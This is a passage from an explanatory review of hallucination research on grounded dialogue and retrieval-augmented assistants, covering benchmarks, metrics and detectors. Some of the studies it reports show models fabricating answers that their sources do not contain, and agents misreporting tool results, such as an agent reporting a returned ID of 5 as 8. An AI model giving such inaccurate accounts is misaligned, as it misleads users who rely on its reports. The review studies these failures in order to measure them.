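Larger GPT-2 models hallucinated less when they were given the gold snippet. With retrieved text, the improvement stopped early, and XL did no better than Large. A larger model seems to make better use of a good snippet, but it can't find a fact that the snippet doesn't contain.

In 2021, Shuster and colleagues didn't find even that much benefit from larger models. They gave retrieved passages to three sizes of BlenderBot, a chatbot trained on online discussions. On new topics, Knowledge F1 fell from 21.3 with 90 million parameters to 18.7 with 3 billion. The researchers suggest that the larger model relied on its conversational fluency instead of the passages. The lower score means that the larger BlenderBot shared fewer words with the human's source, but it doesn't show that the model made more false statements. Two sizes of T5 scored about the same as each other.

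### Is random sampling to blame?

If random sampling causes many errors, as Dziri and colleagues conjectured, beam search should make fewer than nucleus sampling. Santhanam and colleagues' results allow a test, since they ran both on the same models and conversations. Their third method, delayed beam search, samples the first few words and then switches to beam search. These rates are averages over the four model sizes:

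| Snippet | Beam search | Nucleus sampling (p = 0.9) | Delayed beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 15.7% | 10.6% | 13.9% |
| Nearest neighbour | 24.5% | 23.5% | 22.9% |
| DPR | 30.8% | 31.2% | 29.3% |

With the gold snippet, nucleus sampling did better than beam search at every model size except the smallest, but the two methods performed almost equally with retrieved text. About the same number of replies passed the filter for each method with the gold snippet (264 for beam search and 258 for nucleus sampling), so nucleus sampling probably didn't do better just because the filter removed more of its worst replies. These results don't support the idea that sampling was a major cause of errors.

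Shuster and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In one of their FiD-RAG models, Knowledge F1 was 27.8 with beam search, 23.5 with cautious nucleus sampling (p = 0.3) and 20.2 with p = 0.9, and they took the drop as a sign of more hallucination. But nobody judged those replies, and the score may have dropped because sampling led the model to different words or different true facts. The human judgements are more direct evidence, despite the low agreement, but they too cover all made-up content, not just altered facts.

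*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, which tested 35 open-weight models on questions about computer-generated documents. Some questions were about people or things that appear nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer was a fabrication. Roig, who works at the AI company Kamiwaza, compared temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token, with 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. Temperature 0 gave the least fabrication in 42 of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, and one of the higher settings did in the other 48.

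Roig concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models. But three of the four settings were above zero, so if temperature made no difference, one of those three would have come out best in about 68 of 90 cases. Temperature 0 came out best more often than chance would predict. The effect of temperature was usually small in either direction, and the choice of model mattered far more.

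### When the passage contradicts memory

Current models have stored far more facts than GPT-2 had, so a source can contradict more of what they have memorized. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* planted false answers to 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. In one condition, the model saw a single sentence containing the false answer and then the question. In another, it first answered from memory, then received the false sentence in the next turn and answered again. The last column comes from a separate run on 100 questions, with instructions to rely on the model's own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors.

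| Model | Followed the false sentence | After first answering from memory | Same, well-known subjects only | When told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

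When told to use only the document, all five models followed it every time. The instruction had a larger effect than anything else the study varied.

The third column matters most for dialogue. If a model has already told a user that Ireland is the largest of the British Isles, and a search then returns "second-largest", the earlier answer may make the model less likely to accept the correction. The experiment doesn't fully isolate this effect, because the second turn also told the model that a new source disagreed, which the single-sentence condition didn't. About a quarter of DeepSeek's second answers gave neither name, so answering from memory doesn't fully explain its low figure.

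When a single-turn prompt reminded Llama of its earlier answer from memory, the model switched to the new name in 83.0% of cases where that answer was wrong, but only 56.6% where it was right. This is somewhat reassuring, but the other four models showed no clear difference.

Some experiments suggest that older open models can be much less likely to change their answers when given false text. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) gave a Llama, a Mistral and a Gemma model about 5,900 questions, each with a false passage. The passage changed the answer in 46%, 54% and 42% of cases, respectively. The two experiments used different models, questions and kinds of false text, so it is impossible to tell which difference explains the gap.

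Rankings may be a special case because many of them change. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were least likely to accept supplied text about facts that change over time or are in dispute, and that this predicted resistance better than a fact's popularity did. This would be a problem for facts like tennis rankings, where the supplied page is more likely to be current than the model's memory. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* found no such effect when it used the number of edits to each subject's entry in the database Wikidata as its measure. But its questions were mostly about things that don't change, such as a film's director, so it hardly tested rankings.

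Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, changed a value, typically a year, everywhere it appeared in five retrieved passages and asked the question again. If the model still gave the original value, the answer must have come from memory. This happened with 1.2% of the claims from the smallest Qwen2.5 model they tested (0.5 billion parameters) and 13.3% of those from the largest (14 billion). Because all five Qwen models come from one family, the comparison comes closer to isolating size than most studies do. Size isn't the only factor, though, since Llama-3.1-8B reached 15.7%, more than a Qwen model almost twice as large.

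This result is compatible with the GPT-2 experiment, where larger models did better, departing less from a gold snippet that was generally true. The passages here were false, and larger models had more correct facts in memory that contradicted them.

The rates also depended on how the experiment was done. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered from memory instead of the source 4.6% of the time when the false year was 2 to 5 years off, and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. In an earlier version, changing only the text of the passages and not their titles had roughly doubled the measured rates. Using ten passages instead of one made no significant difference. In about a quarter of its records, the largest Qwen model gave both the false value and the one from its memory instead of choosing between them, and added that the source seemed wrong. That would often be the most useful reply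 in conversation.

### When the answer is missing

A search can also return passages that don't contain the answer. Ideally, the model then says it doesn't know. *IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 questions built from Wikipedia sentences and the pages they cite. It compared cases where the top five results included every page needed with cases where at least one was missing.

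| Model | All pages found: wrong | All pages found: declined | Page missing: wrong | Page missing: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 22.4% | 3.4% | 31.0% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5 | 15.5% | 1.8% | 18.1% | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20.3% | 10.0% | 18.3% | 52.0% |

Do and colleagues conclude that leading models already read reliably, since they mostly decline to answer when the search fails rather than make something up. But the two sets contain different questions, and those for which the search fails may also be harder to answer, so the comparison confounds search quality with question difficulty. Also, not all the errors made with every page present are misreadings. About a fifth of the questions rest on a false premise, and GPT-4.1 recognized only 2.8% of those, which could account for most of its 22.4% error rate.

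Roig's test included questions that had no answer. With each model at its best temperature and the shortest document length, 32,000 tokens, the best model fabricated an answer to 1.2% of these questions and the median model to about 25%. Fabrication usually increased with longer collections. At 200,000 tokens, the rate had risen from 7.0% to 10.3% for Qwen3 Next 80B and from 7.0% to 69.5% for GLM 4.6. Length and the number of documents grew together, so the test can't separate their effects. The model's family mattered more than its size. Llama 3.1 fabricated 40.0% of the time with 8 billion parameters, 49.5% with 70 billion and 26.5% with 405 billion. Models that were good at finding facts could also fabricate often. In its best overall run, the 70-billion-parameter Llama answered 90% of questions about single documents correctly but invented an answer to 53% of the questions that had none.

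In August 2026, do Rosario, Younes and Pires tested three commercial retrieval systems for *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026). They collected one web document for each of 1,000 factual questions and loaded the same documents into each system. For 18 questions, the document turned out not to contain the answer, and the team kept these questions as "knowledge-gap canaries". A system that relies only on its documents should decline to answer them, so any answer, even a correct one, must come from another source, presumably parametric memory. The team asked each system all 18 questions three times, giving 54 attempts per system.

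| System | Underlying model | Canaries answered | Of those, correct | Accuracy on all questions | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | 6 | 86.6% | 11.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 12 of 54 (22.2%) | 6 | 94.8% | 3.3% |
| Gemini | Gemini 3 Flash | 53 of 54 (98.1%) | 33 | 96.8% | 0.2% |

Gemini's system had the highest accuracy partly because it almost never declined. Ordinary accuracy gives the same zero for a false answer as for "I don't know", so guessing can only help. Do Rosario and colleagues therefore also used a score that subtracts 4 points for each wrong answer. If a system has probability p of being right, it gains on average from answering only when

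p − 4(1 − p) > 0, or p > 0.8

They counted every canary answer as wrong. On this score, OpenAI's system came first, Gemini's second and CustomGPT.ai's third.

The gap between Gemini's 98.1% and the other two rates is too large to put down to chance, even with only 18 questions. The other two rates differ by a single question. All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, although they released their logs and their own product came last on their main score. OpenAI's and Gemini's systems were also given instructions to rely on the documents and wording for declining, while CustomGPT.ai's never received the instruction to decline, which should have made it answer more canaries.

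Each product has its own model, search and settings, so the study can't attribute the gap to any one of them. The results suggest that a policy on when to answer accounts for much of it. Outside the canaries, 89% of the times CustomGPT.ai's system declined to answer, its search had returned no citations. Gemini's system nearly always had some retrieved text and nearly always answered.

Most of the wrong answers to the other 982 questions came with sources attached. Sources accompanied 98% of CustomGPT.ai's errors and all of Gemini's, although the two systems made only 64 and 70 errors respectively in about 3,000 answers each. The logs record that the search returned something but not whether the returned text contained the answer, so they can't be used to tell whether a model misread a relevant passage or received an irrelevant one.

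## How well automatic checks catch altered facts

Comparing every reply with its source by hand is slow, so researchers often use a program instead. The simplest programs count the words a reply shares with its snippet, and the Ireland error barely lowers their scores.

### Counting shared words

"Ireland is the second-largest island of the British Isles" has ten words if "second" and "largest" count separately. Two fractions compare a reply with it:

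precision = shared words / words in the reply

recall = shared words / words in the snippet

F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Reply | Faithful? | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland is the second-largest island of the British Isles. | Yes | 10/10 | 10/10 | 1.00 |
| Ireland is the largest island of the British Isles. | No | 9/9 | 9/10 | 0.95 |
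| Ireland is the third-largest island of the British Isles. | No | 9/10 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| Great Britain is the second-largest island of the British Isles. | No | 9/11 | 9/10 | 0.86 |
| Only one island in that group is bigger. | Yes | 2/8 | 2/10 | 0.22 |

The last reply is faithful in a conversation about Ireland and the British Isles, because Ireland is the second-largest of those islands and only one is bigger. It still scores far below the three false replies, so any cut-off low enough to accept it would also accept them.

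Scores that take word order into account have the same problem. BLEU-4, which counts matching runs of one to four words, gives the false "largest" reply 0.67 and the paraphrase 0. ROUGE-L, which uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, gives the same two replies 0.95 and 0.11. Word order does help with some comparisons. If the snippet is "Great Britain is larger than Ireland", plain F1 gives "Ireland is larger than Great Britain" a perfect score, but BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L do not.

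Knowledge F1, which Shuster and colleagues used in their retrieval experiments, is this same F1 measured against the sentence the human speaker used. It is still useful for checking whether a system draws on its snippets at all. An average near zero over thousands of replies suggests that the generator is not using them, and an average near 1 means it is copying. The score takes very little compute and is always the same for the same text, so it works well for comparing two versions of one system.

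### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier, or NLI model (short for natural language inference), reads the snippet and the reply together and gives a probability to each of three labels. With the same snippet, it should label these replies as follows:

| Reply | Correct label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only one island in that group is bigger. | Entailment | The snippet guarantees it. |
| Ireland is the third-largest island in Europe. | Neutral | The snippet doesn't mention Europe. |
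| Ireland is the largest island of the British Isles. | Contradiction | One island can't be both largest and second-largest. |

In principle this is the right test, since a faithful reply is defined in terms of entailment. In practice the Ireland error can be hard to catch. Dropping a describing word usually leaves a sentence true. For example, if Ireland is a green island, it is an island. A classifier that has learned this pattern from its training data would wrongly treat "largest" as a safe shortening of "second-largest".

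Conversation adds two difficulties. A classifier can't resolve a phrase like "that group" unless its input includes the earlier turns. And many replies mix a fact with a personal remark. In an example from Santhanam and colleagues, the speaker professes a love of pecan pie and adds, consistent with the snippet, that people often serve it with whipped cream, vanilla ice cream or hard sauce. Annotators called the reply consistent, but all four of the standard entailment classifiers shown for this example labeled it "not enough info", evidently because no snippet can support the speaker's love of pie.

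### Asking questions about the reply

Q², a method from Honovich and colleagues, replaces one overall judgement with several small ones. Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, describe how it works. The program generates a question from the reply, looks for an answer in the snippet, and uses an entailment-style score to compare that answer with the reply. For the false Ireland reply, the questions might be these:

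| Part of the reply | Question | Likely answer from the snippet | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | What is the largest island of the British Isles? | Ireland | Yes |
| the British Isles | Ireland is the largest island of what? | the British Isles | Yes |
| the largest island of the British Isles | What is Ireland? | the second-largest island of the British Isles | No |

The first question should have no answer, because the snippet doesn't name the largest island. But Ireland is the only island it names, so a program designed for answerable questions will probably pick it. Only the third question exposes the error, and only if the final comparison detects the word "second". If the program averages the three results, the false reply gets two-thirds of the marks.

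The faithful paraphrase could do worse, because the answer to "How many islands in that group are bigger?" is "one", a word that doesn't appear in the snippet.

### What BEGIN found

To test such metrics, Dziri and colleagues built BEGIN, a collection of 12,288 replies from four models, each trained on Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and Topical-Chat in turn. Three annotators labelled each reply by majority vote. They found 23.5% of the replies fully attributable (the snippet supports everything in them), 6.4% generic (such as "I don't know about that"), and 70.1% not attributable.

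That last group contains very different things. According to the snippet in one conversation, Ringo Starr, George Carlin and Alec Baldwin narrated *Thomas the Tank Engine*, and *Pokémon* has over 750 episodes. The model replied that *Pokémon* appeared on television in 1952, that Ringo Starr created it, that George Carlin directed it and that there were 100 episodes. The episode count contradicts the snippet, the date is not in it, and the names come from a sentence about another programme.

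In a pilot study, the team tried to label contradictions separately from other unsupported statements and from off-topic replies. They dropped the idea because the boundaries were hard to define and annotate, as the *Pokémon* reply suggests. As a result, BEGIN can show how well a metric detects unsupported content in general, but not how many altered facts that metric catches.

The team tested eight metrics: BLEU-4, ROUGE-L, word-overlap F1, three scores that use neural networks to compare meaning (BERTScore, BARTScore and BLEURT), Q² and entailment classifiers. On average, the first seven gave attributable replies higher scores than other replies, but the score ranges overlapped so much that no cut-off could separate the groups. The word-overlap and meaning-based scores also tended to rate generic replies below unattributable ones, so a model would often have scored higher by making something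 up than by admitting ignorance.

The most serious failure appeared when Dziri and colleagues sorted the replies by the length of the stretches each had copied from its snippet. All seven scores were higher on average for unattributable replies with long copied stretches than for attributable replies in fresh wording. The classifiers also often accepted unsupported replies that reused the snippet's words. The false Ireland reply is a clear example of such copying, with one stretch of three words from the snippet and another of six making up the whole reply. Q² did somewhat better than the other six scores, as the only one that still clearly separated attributable from unattributable replies in fresh wording.

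All the metrics did worse with long sources. Replies to the CMU-DoG and Topical-Chat snippets, which average 215 and 271 words, got nearly the same scores whether or not they were attributable. Word overlap did worse partly because a source much longer than the reply limits the F1 score. A 20-word reply copied straight from a 271-word snippet has a recall of 7%, so its F1 can't exceed 0.14.

The team turned two language models, T5 and RoBERTa, into classifiers that had to choose among BEGIN's three labels. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, as a percentage.

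| Training data | T5 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (general sentence pairs) | 34.6 | 36.4 |
| DNLI (sentence pairs from dialogue) | 25.6 | 27.2 |
| AugWow (artificial dialogue replies) | 37.8 | 29.7 |
| BEGIN's own artificial errors | 45.9 | 41.1 |
| MNLI, then BEGIN's own artificial errors | 45.3 | 45.2 |

The classifiers trained on DNLI did no better than a program that called every reply "not attributable", which would score about 27. However, part of the failure comes from how the team translated the label "neutral" as "generic". A classifier that correctly judged the remark about Ireland and Europe to be neutral would have lost marks, because BEGIN counts such a remark as not attributable. The low scores for MNLI and DNLI therefore probably make entailment classifiers look worse than they are.

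### Training a detector on artificial errors

Real errors are expensive to collect and label, so several teams have made their own. Santhanam and colleagues built a training set called Conv-FEVER from Wizard of Wikipedia. They treated 68,957 human replies as consistent with their snippets and made 318,937 inconsistent examples in three ways:

- Random pairing, which gave a reply or a snippet from one conversation to another, produced 43% of the examples.
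- Negation, which turned "the restrictions were lifted" into "the restrictions weren't lifted", produced 34%.
- Entity swaps, such as changing 1995 to 1971 in a snippet, produced 23%.

The team trained a detector on these artificial errors and tested it on the 584 GPT-2 replies that in-house annotators had judged. It found 4.6% of the inconsistent replies. The table compares it with two entailment classifiers and with FactCC, an earlier detector for news summaries that was trained on similar errors.

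| Detector | Inconsistent replies found | Share of its warnings that were right | Consistent replies it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-FEVER | 4.6% | 85.7% | 99.8% |
| FactCC | 41.1% | 30.1% | 73.0% |
| Classifier trained on VitaminC and FEVER | 85.2% | 34.1% | 53.4% |
| Classifier trained on MNLI | 93.0% | 31.6% | 43.1% |

Santhanam and colleagues point out that their detector has the best F1 on consistent replies, at 88.0%. This is weak evidence for the detector, because a program that passed every reply would score about as well or better. The entailment classifiers, by contrast, found most of the errors, but about two-thirds of their warnings were false alarms. They answered "not enough info" for 58% of replies, which the team counted as inconsistent.

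The training data may explain why the Conv-FEVER detector missed so much. A reply from a random conversation is usually off topic, so a detector can spot it without checking its facts closely. The examples labeled consistent weren't all supported by their sources either, given how much unsupported material the audit of Wizard of Wikipedia found in human replies.

Das and colleagues created subtler errors for FADE, a dataset based on OpenDialKG and its graph of facts. They used a program to swap entities in ways that matched their eight types of error. Suppose a user asks who directed *The Dark Knight*, and the answer is Christopher Nolan. The table shows what might replace his name for six of the types, and how well the best detector did on each.

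| Replacement for Christopher Nolan | How the program chooses it | Errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steven Spielberg | Similar entity, outside the nearby facts | 68.8% | 74.8% |
| Joe Biden | Dissimilar entity of the same kind, outside the nearby facts | 87.6% | 87.4% |
| Warner Bros. | Entity of a related kind, outside the nearby facts | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| *The Dark Knight Rises* | Closely related entity from the nearby facts | 83.9% | 87.1% |
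| United States of America | Loosely related entity from the nearby facts | 89.0% | 90.9% |
| *Batman Begins* | Entity from the nearby facts that has already come up in the conversation | 86.6% | 88.0% |

Detectors scored F1s of 88.1% and 91.3% on the other two types, which also corrupt earlier turns of the conversation. The Spielberg type was the hardest to detect and the one Das and colleagues found most often in real GPT-2 replies.

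The best FADE detector from Das and colleagues reached an F1 of 94.0% on 500 examples that people had checked, compared with 12.5% for a classifier trained on MNLI. But 300 of the 500 were swaps made by the same program that produced the training data. The MNLI classifier did better on two other benchmarks, scoring 61.1% on BEGIN and 81.6% on FaithDial, while the best FADE detector scored 55.1% and 71.4%. Das and colleagues attribute this reversal to the benchmarks' errors, which are mostly replies that go beyond the evidence rather than misplaced entities. That seems right, and it means that a high score on one kind of error doesn't show how well a detector will perform on another.

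### Do the artificial errors include changed ranks?

Conv-FEVER includes altered ranks mostly by accident, if at all. Its negations would turn "Ireland is the second-largest island" into "Ireland isn't the second-largest island", and its entity swaps would usually change the place. A few swaps may have changed a rank, because they relied on spaCy, a language-processing tool whose standard English models also tag words like "second" as entities. Santhanam and colleagues have no category for such changes and didn't count them.

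The errors BEGIN created for training come a little closer to a changed rank. BEGIN replaced some entities with others of the same kind, which could turn "second" into "third", and replaced adjectives with their opposites, which could turn "largest" into "smallest". FADE's errors are less similar. Its facts are mostly about things like who wrote a book or when a film came out, and swapping an entity would give Ireland's rank to Iceland without changing the rank.

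None of these methods deletes words, though deleting one word is enough to turn "second-largest" into "largest". A program could easily make thousands of such errors by removing the ordinal from every ranked sentence in a dataset. Without such a test, these detectors' scores are very weak evidence of how many rank errors they would catch.

### Large models as judges

Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used large language models to check replies. They give the model the snippet, the conversation and the reply, and instruct it to decide whether anything in the reply contradicts the snippet or isn't supported by it.

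*HalluDial* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2024) contains 146,856 replies for testing such judges, all based on conversations from *FaithDial*. Five models wrote 91,785 of them in the ordinary way, and GPT-4 labelled 23.6% of these as hallucinated. GPT-4 also wrote 36,714 deliberately false replies, half with altered facts ("factuality" hallucinations) and half with unsupported additions ("faithfulness" hallucinations). The remaining 18,357 are faithful replies taken from *FaithDial*.

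One of the deliberately created errors involves a superlative. According to the snippet, surveys in Europe and the United States found that purple is the colour people most often associate with royalty, magic, mystery and piety. The false reply keeps "most often" but changes the colour to green and the survey locations to Asia and Africa.

Luo and colleagues also trained a judge of their own, HalluJudge, by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. These are its macro-F1 scores beside those of other models:

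| Judge | Errors made to order | Ordinary replies |
|---|---|---|
| HalluJudge | 98.1% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | 80.5% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o | 78.8% | 70.7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.5% | 53.5% |

HalluJudge came first overall, with 84.9%, because it was almost perfect on the deliberately created errors. On ordinary replies it was far weaker than the GPT-4 models, with 79.4% accuracy. A judge that never found an error would have scored about 76% there. Luo and colleagues suggest that HalluJudge is too small for the harder task. Another possible explanation is that, in the part of the data with deliberate errors, GPT-4 wrote every false reply and people wrote the faithful ones, so a trained judge could score well by recognizing GPT-4's style.

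The labels on the ordinary replies are also doubtful. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 produced them, yet when the same model was tested as a judge, it often disagreed with its own labels and scored only 69.3%. The labelling prompt included three worked examples and a faithful reply to the same message, while the judging prompt included neither, so the model's verdict depended heavily on what else was in the prompt. *HalluDial* doesn't report separate scores for altered facts and additions.

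Luo and colleagues also showed judges a faithful and a false reply side by side and asked which was false. One model, Vicuna-33B, was right 98% of the time when the false reply came second but only 8% of the time when it came first, because it nearly always chose the second. GPT-4 averaged 88%, and its accuracy differed by less than five points between the two orders.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) report scores by type of error in *HAD*. They had GPT-4o insert 11 kinds of error into correct answers for tasks such as summarizing, dialogue and question answering. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on about 90,000 examples to name, locate and correct the errors. The test set contains 1,124 errors that the researchers checked themselves and an equal number of correct answers. The 14-billion-parameter version was right about whether an answer contained an error 89.1% of the time, compared with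 63.1% for GPT-4o.

| Error | Test cases | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the input | 150 | 63.3% |
| Adds something the input doesn't support | 127 | 83.5% |
| Leaves out a required detail | 95 | 67.4% |
| Contradicts itself | 152 | 71.1% |
| States a wrong fact from memory | 66 | 31.8% |
| Confuses or misinterprets known facts | 54 | 16.7% |

The model identified unsupported additions much more reliably than altered facts, and the 20-point gap is too large to be chance. But an answer counted as correct only if the model detected an error and also chose the right type. Xu and colleagues report that it often confused contradictions of the input with self-contradictions, so it probably detected more than 63.3% of the altered facts. The Ireland reply could cause a similar mix-up, since it contradicts the snippet by leaving out a detail.

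These errors are also artificial, and the advantage shrank on real ones. On the summaries in *FaithBench*, the same model had a balanced accuracy of 51.9%, where 50% is chance. A version trained only to answer yes or no reached 57.7%, and GPT-4o reached 56.3%. *FaithBench* is deliberately hard for detectors, but CH-Wang and colleagues' probes showed the same pattern.

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 newer models as judges on two tasks, in English and Chinese. The first task used encyclopedia passages and answers to questions, some with planted errors. The judges received no source, so they had to recognize false statements from what they already knew. The second task used records of AI agents at work, including their instructions, reasoning and the results their tools returned. In both tasks, a judge could answer "uncertain" for half a mark.

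| Judge | English text: accuracy | English text: locating the error (F1) | English agents: accuracy | Chinese agents: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 73.0% | 72.3% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1% | 47.0% | 65.8% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 42.9% | 72.4% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 61.8% | 28.3% | 70.3% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.8% | 23.7% | 52.8% | 49.9% |

Even the models that detected an error in a passage often failed to locate it. A user who learns only that a reply about Ireland contains an error still has to work out whether the island, the rank or the region is wrong.

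Qiu and colleagues graded the text errors as obvious, moderate or subtle. Judges flagged 87.5% of passages with obvious errors, 76.7% with moderate errors and 81.6% with subtle errors. Subtle passages may have been easier than moderate ones because they could contain several errors at once. One example, about a popular song, has six errors, including a recording number that is off by one and a run of 28 weeks instead of 29. The passage keeps the song's rank as the fifth record of 1946 but adds a made-up magazine citation to confirm it.

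In the agent records, perception errors, as Qiu and colleagues call them, are very similar to misreported snippets. The agent calls the right tool, gets a correct result and then distorts or omits part of it. In one case, a database returned an author's ID as 5 and the agent reported it as 8. On average, the judges flagged 83.9% of the records with such errors, compared with 73.3% of those with planning errors. When they flagged a perception error, they identified the correct turn only about half the time.

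The 83.9% overstates how well the judges performed. Across the 14 models, accuracy on agent records averaged about 68% in English and 51% in Chinese, so the judges must also have flagged many records that contained no error. Faulty labels may explain a little of this. The team checked samples by hand and found that 92% of the planted errors in the English records were valid, compared with 84% in the Chinese records.

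The Qwen3 models were better at locating and correcting errors in text when they reasoned before answering, and web search results generally helped more. Fine-tuning two of the models on planted errors raised their scores on similar tests. On errors from other sources, fine-tuning helped with Chinese text but made the models worse at English text and agent records.

Qiu and colleagues also checked whether judges that do well on planted errors do well on natural ones. For English text, the 14 models' accuracies on the two kinds of error had a correlation of 0.95, so planted errors work well for choosing a judge, though poorly for training one. For agent records the correlation was only 0.17, which could easily be due to chance.

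## How often current assistants misreport their sources

In late 2025, GPT-5 failed about 30% of the time on one benchmark that requires models to rely only on a supplied document, and somewhat more than 10% of the time on another. The benchmarks use different tasks and define failure differently, so neither figure is a general error rate. Audits of assistants that search the web have found even higher failure rates, but many of those failures were bad citations rather than altered facts.

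### Answering from a supplied document

FACTS Grounding is the stricter of the two benchmarks. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes its second version, in which the model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens, an instruction to use only that document, and a request that needs a long reply, such as a summary of a French hospital's findings on three kinds of pregnancy complication.

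Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, then check the reply. It fails if any factual claim has no support in the prompt. It also fails if it doesn't properly address the request, because otherwise a model could score well by being vague. For example, a model asked why a company's revenue fell could reply that the company had faced challenges. The score is the percentage of replies that pass, averaged over the two judges.

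Failing a whole reply for one claim makes the scores look low. If a reply contains n claims and each has an independent chance q of being unsupported, then:

P(no unsupported claims) = (1 − q)ⁿ

With 20 claims, a 69% pass rate corresponds to a q (the share of claims that are unsupported) of just under 2%, so a model could fail almost a third of the time even though 98% of its claims are supported.

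The judges also make mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 replies, and the published precision and recall imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 17% of the grounded replies and accepted about half of the ungrounded ones. GPT-5 rejected 27% and accepted about a third. If those rates held for every model, a model that never departed from its document would score about 78%. The best published score, 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, may therefore understate how often that model stays faithful to its document.

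*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes the other benchmark, a public leaderboard that Vectara has run since 2023. Vectara sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations. By late 2025 the top models' scores were so close together that it switched to a harder set of more than 7,700 articles, including legal, medical and technical texts.

Each model must summarize every article in no more than a fifth of the article's length, without inferring anything or using its own knowledge. Vectara's detector, HHEM, gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate excludes articles that a model declines to summarize.

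Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which was new at the time, had a rate of 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 all exceeded 10%. Rates were higher for long articles and complex ones, such as a page from a chip's reference manual. The stronger reasoning models may have done worse because they drew inferences the prompt forbids, but the leaderboard doesn't test that explanation.

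### Answering with a search tool

Cheng and colleagues also tested models that had to find their own sources. FACTS Search has 1,884 questions, and every model uses the same search engine. Gemini 2.0 Flash compares each answer with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The table compares six models' results with their Grounding scores.

| Model | Grounding: passed | Search: correct | Search: not attempted | Search: wrong |
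|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 83.8% | 4.4% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 77.7% | 9.1% | 13.2% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 74.8% | 7.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 73.2% | 16.9% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.9% | 12.6% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 62.4% | 13.0% | 24.6% |

All six models now have successors. Even within this group, newer models weren't always better at keeping to what a document says. Gemini 3 Pro scored five points below Gemini 2.5 Pro on Grounding, and GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5.

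The two tests also rank the models differently. OpenAI's o3 failed nearly two-thirds of the Grounding tasks but did well on Search, where it needed only one correct fact and nobody checked the rest of the reply. Claude 4.5 Opus declined to answer more often than Gemini 3 Pro, so it gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones.

A model may get a FACTS Search question wrong because it misreported a source, searched badly, or relied on a page that was wrong. The judge doesn't have the pages, so its grades don't separate these causes. The questions are also unusually hard because Cheng and colleagues removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching.

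One group of 356 questions chains together facts from Google's database of entities. Some involve superlatives, such as the publication date of the first film a given actor appeared in. These test whether a model can work out a rank, not whether it copies one correctly. Cheng and colleagues don't report a separate score for the group. They also removed questions whose answers might change within five years, which would exclude most sports rankings and many records.

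Both FACTS tests use single requests. *HalluHard*, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, remains difficult for leading models even when they can search the web. In at least some of its tasks, models hallucinate more in later turns.

### Audits of news answers

News organizations have tested the assistants that people use. Their audits cover three failures: misreporting an article, citing the wrong article or none at all, and accurately repeating an article that is wrong.

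The BBC's first audit, published in February 2025, comes closest to measuring misreporting. Its journalists asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news and found significant problems of some kind in 51% of the answers. Among answers that cited BBC content, 19% introduced factual errors, such as wrong numbers or dates. Of the quotations attributed to BBC articles, 13% were altered or missing from the cited article. Altering a quotation is clearly misreporting, but a missing quotation might be invented or might be real with the wrong link.

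The Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested citations in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025). The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight search tools, making 1,600 queries. Each tool had to name the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The task should have been easy, because the researchers used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original in its first three results.

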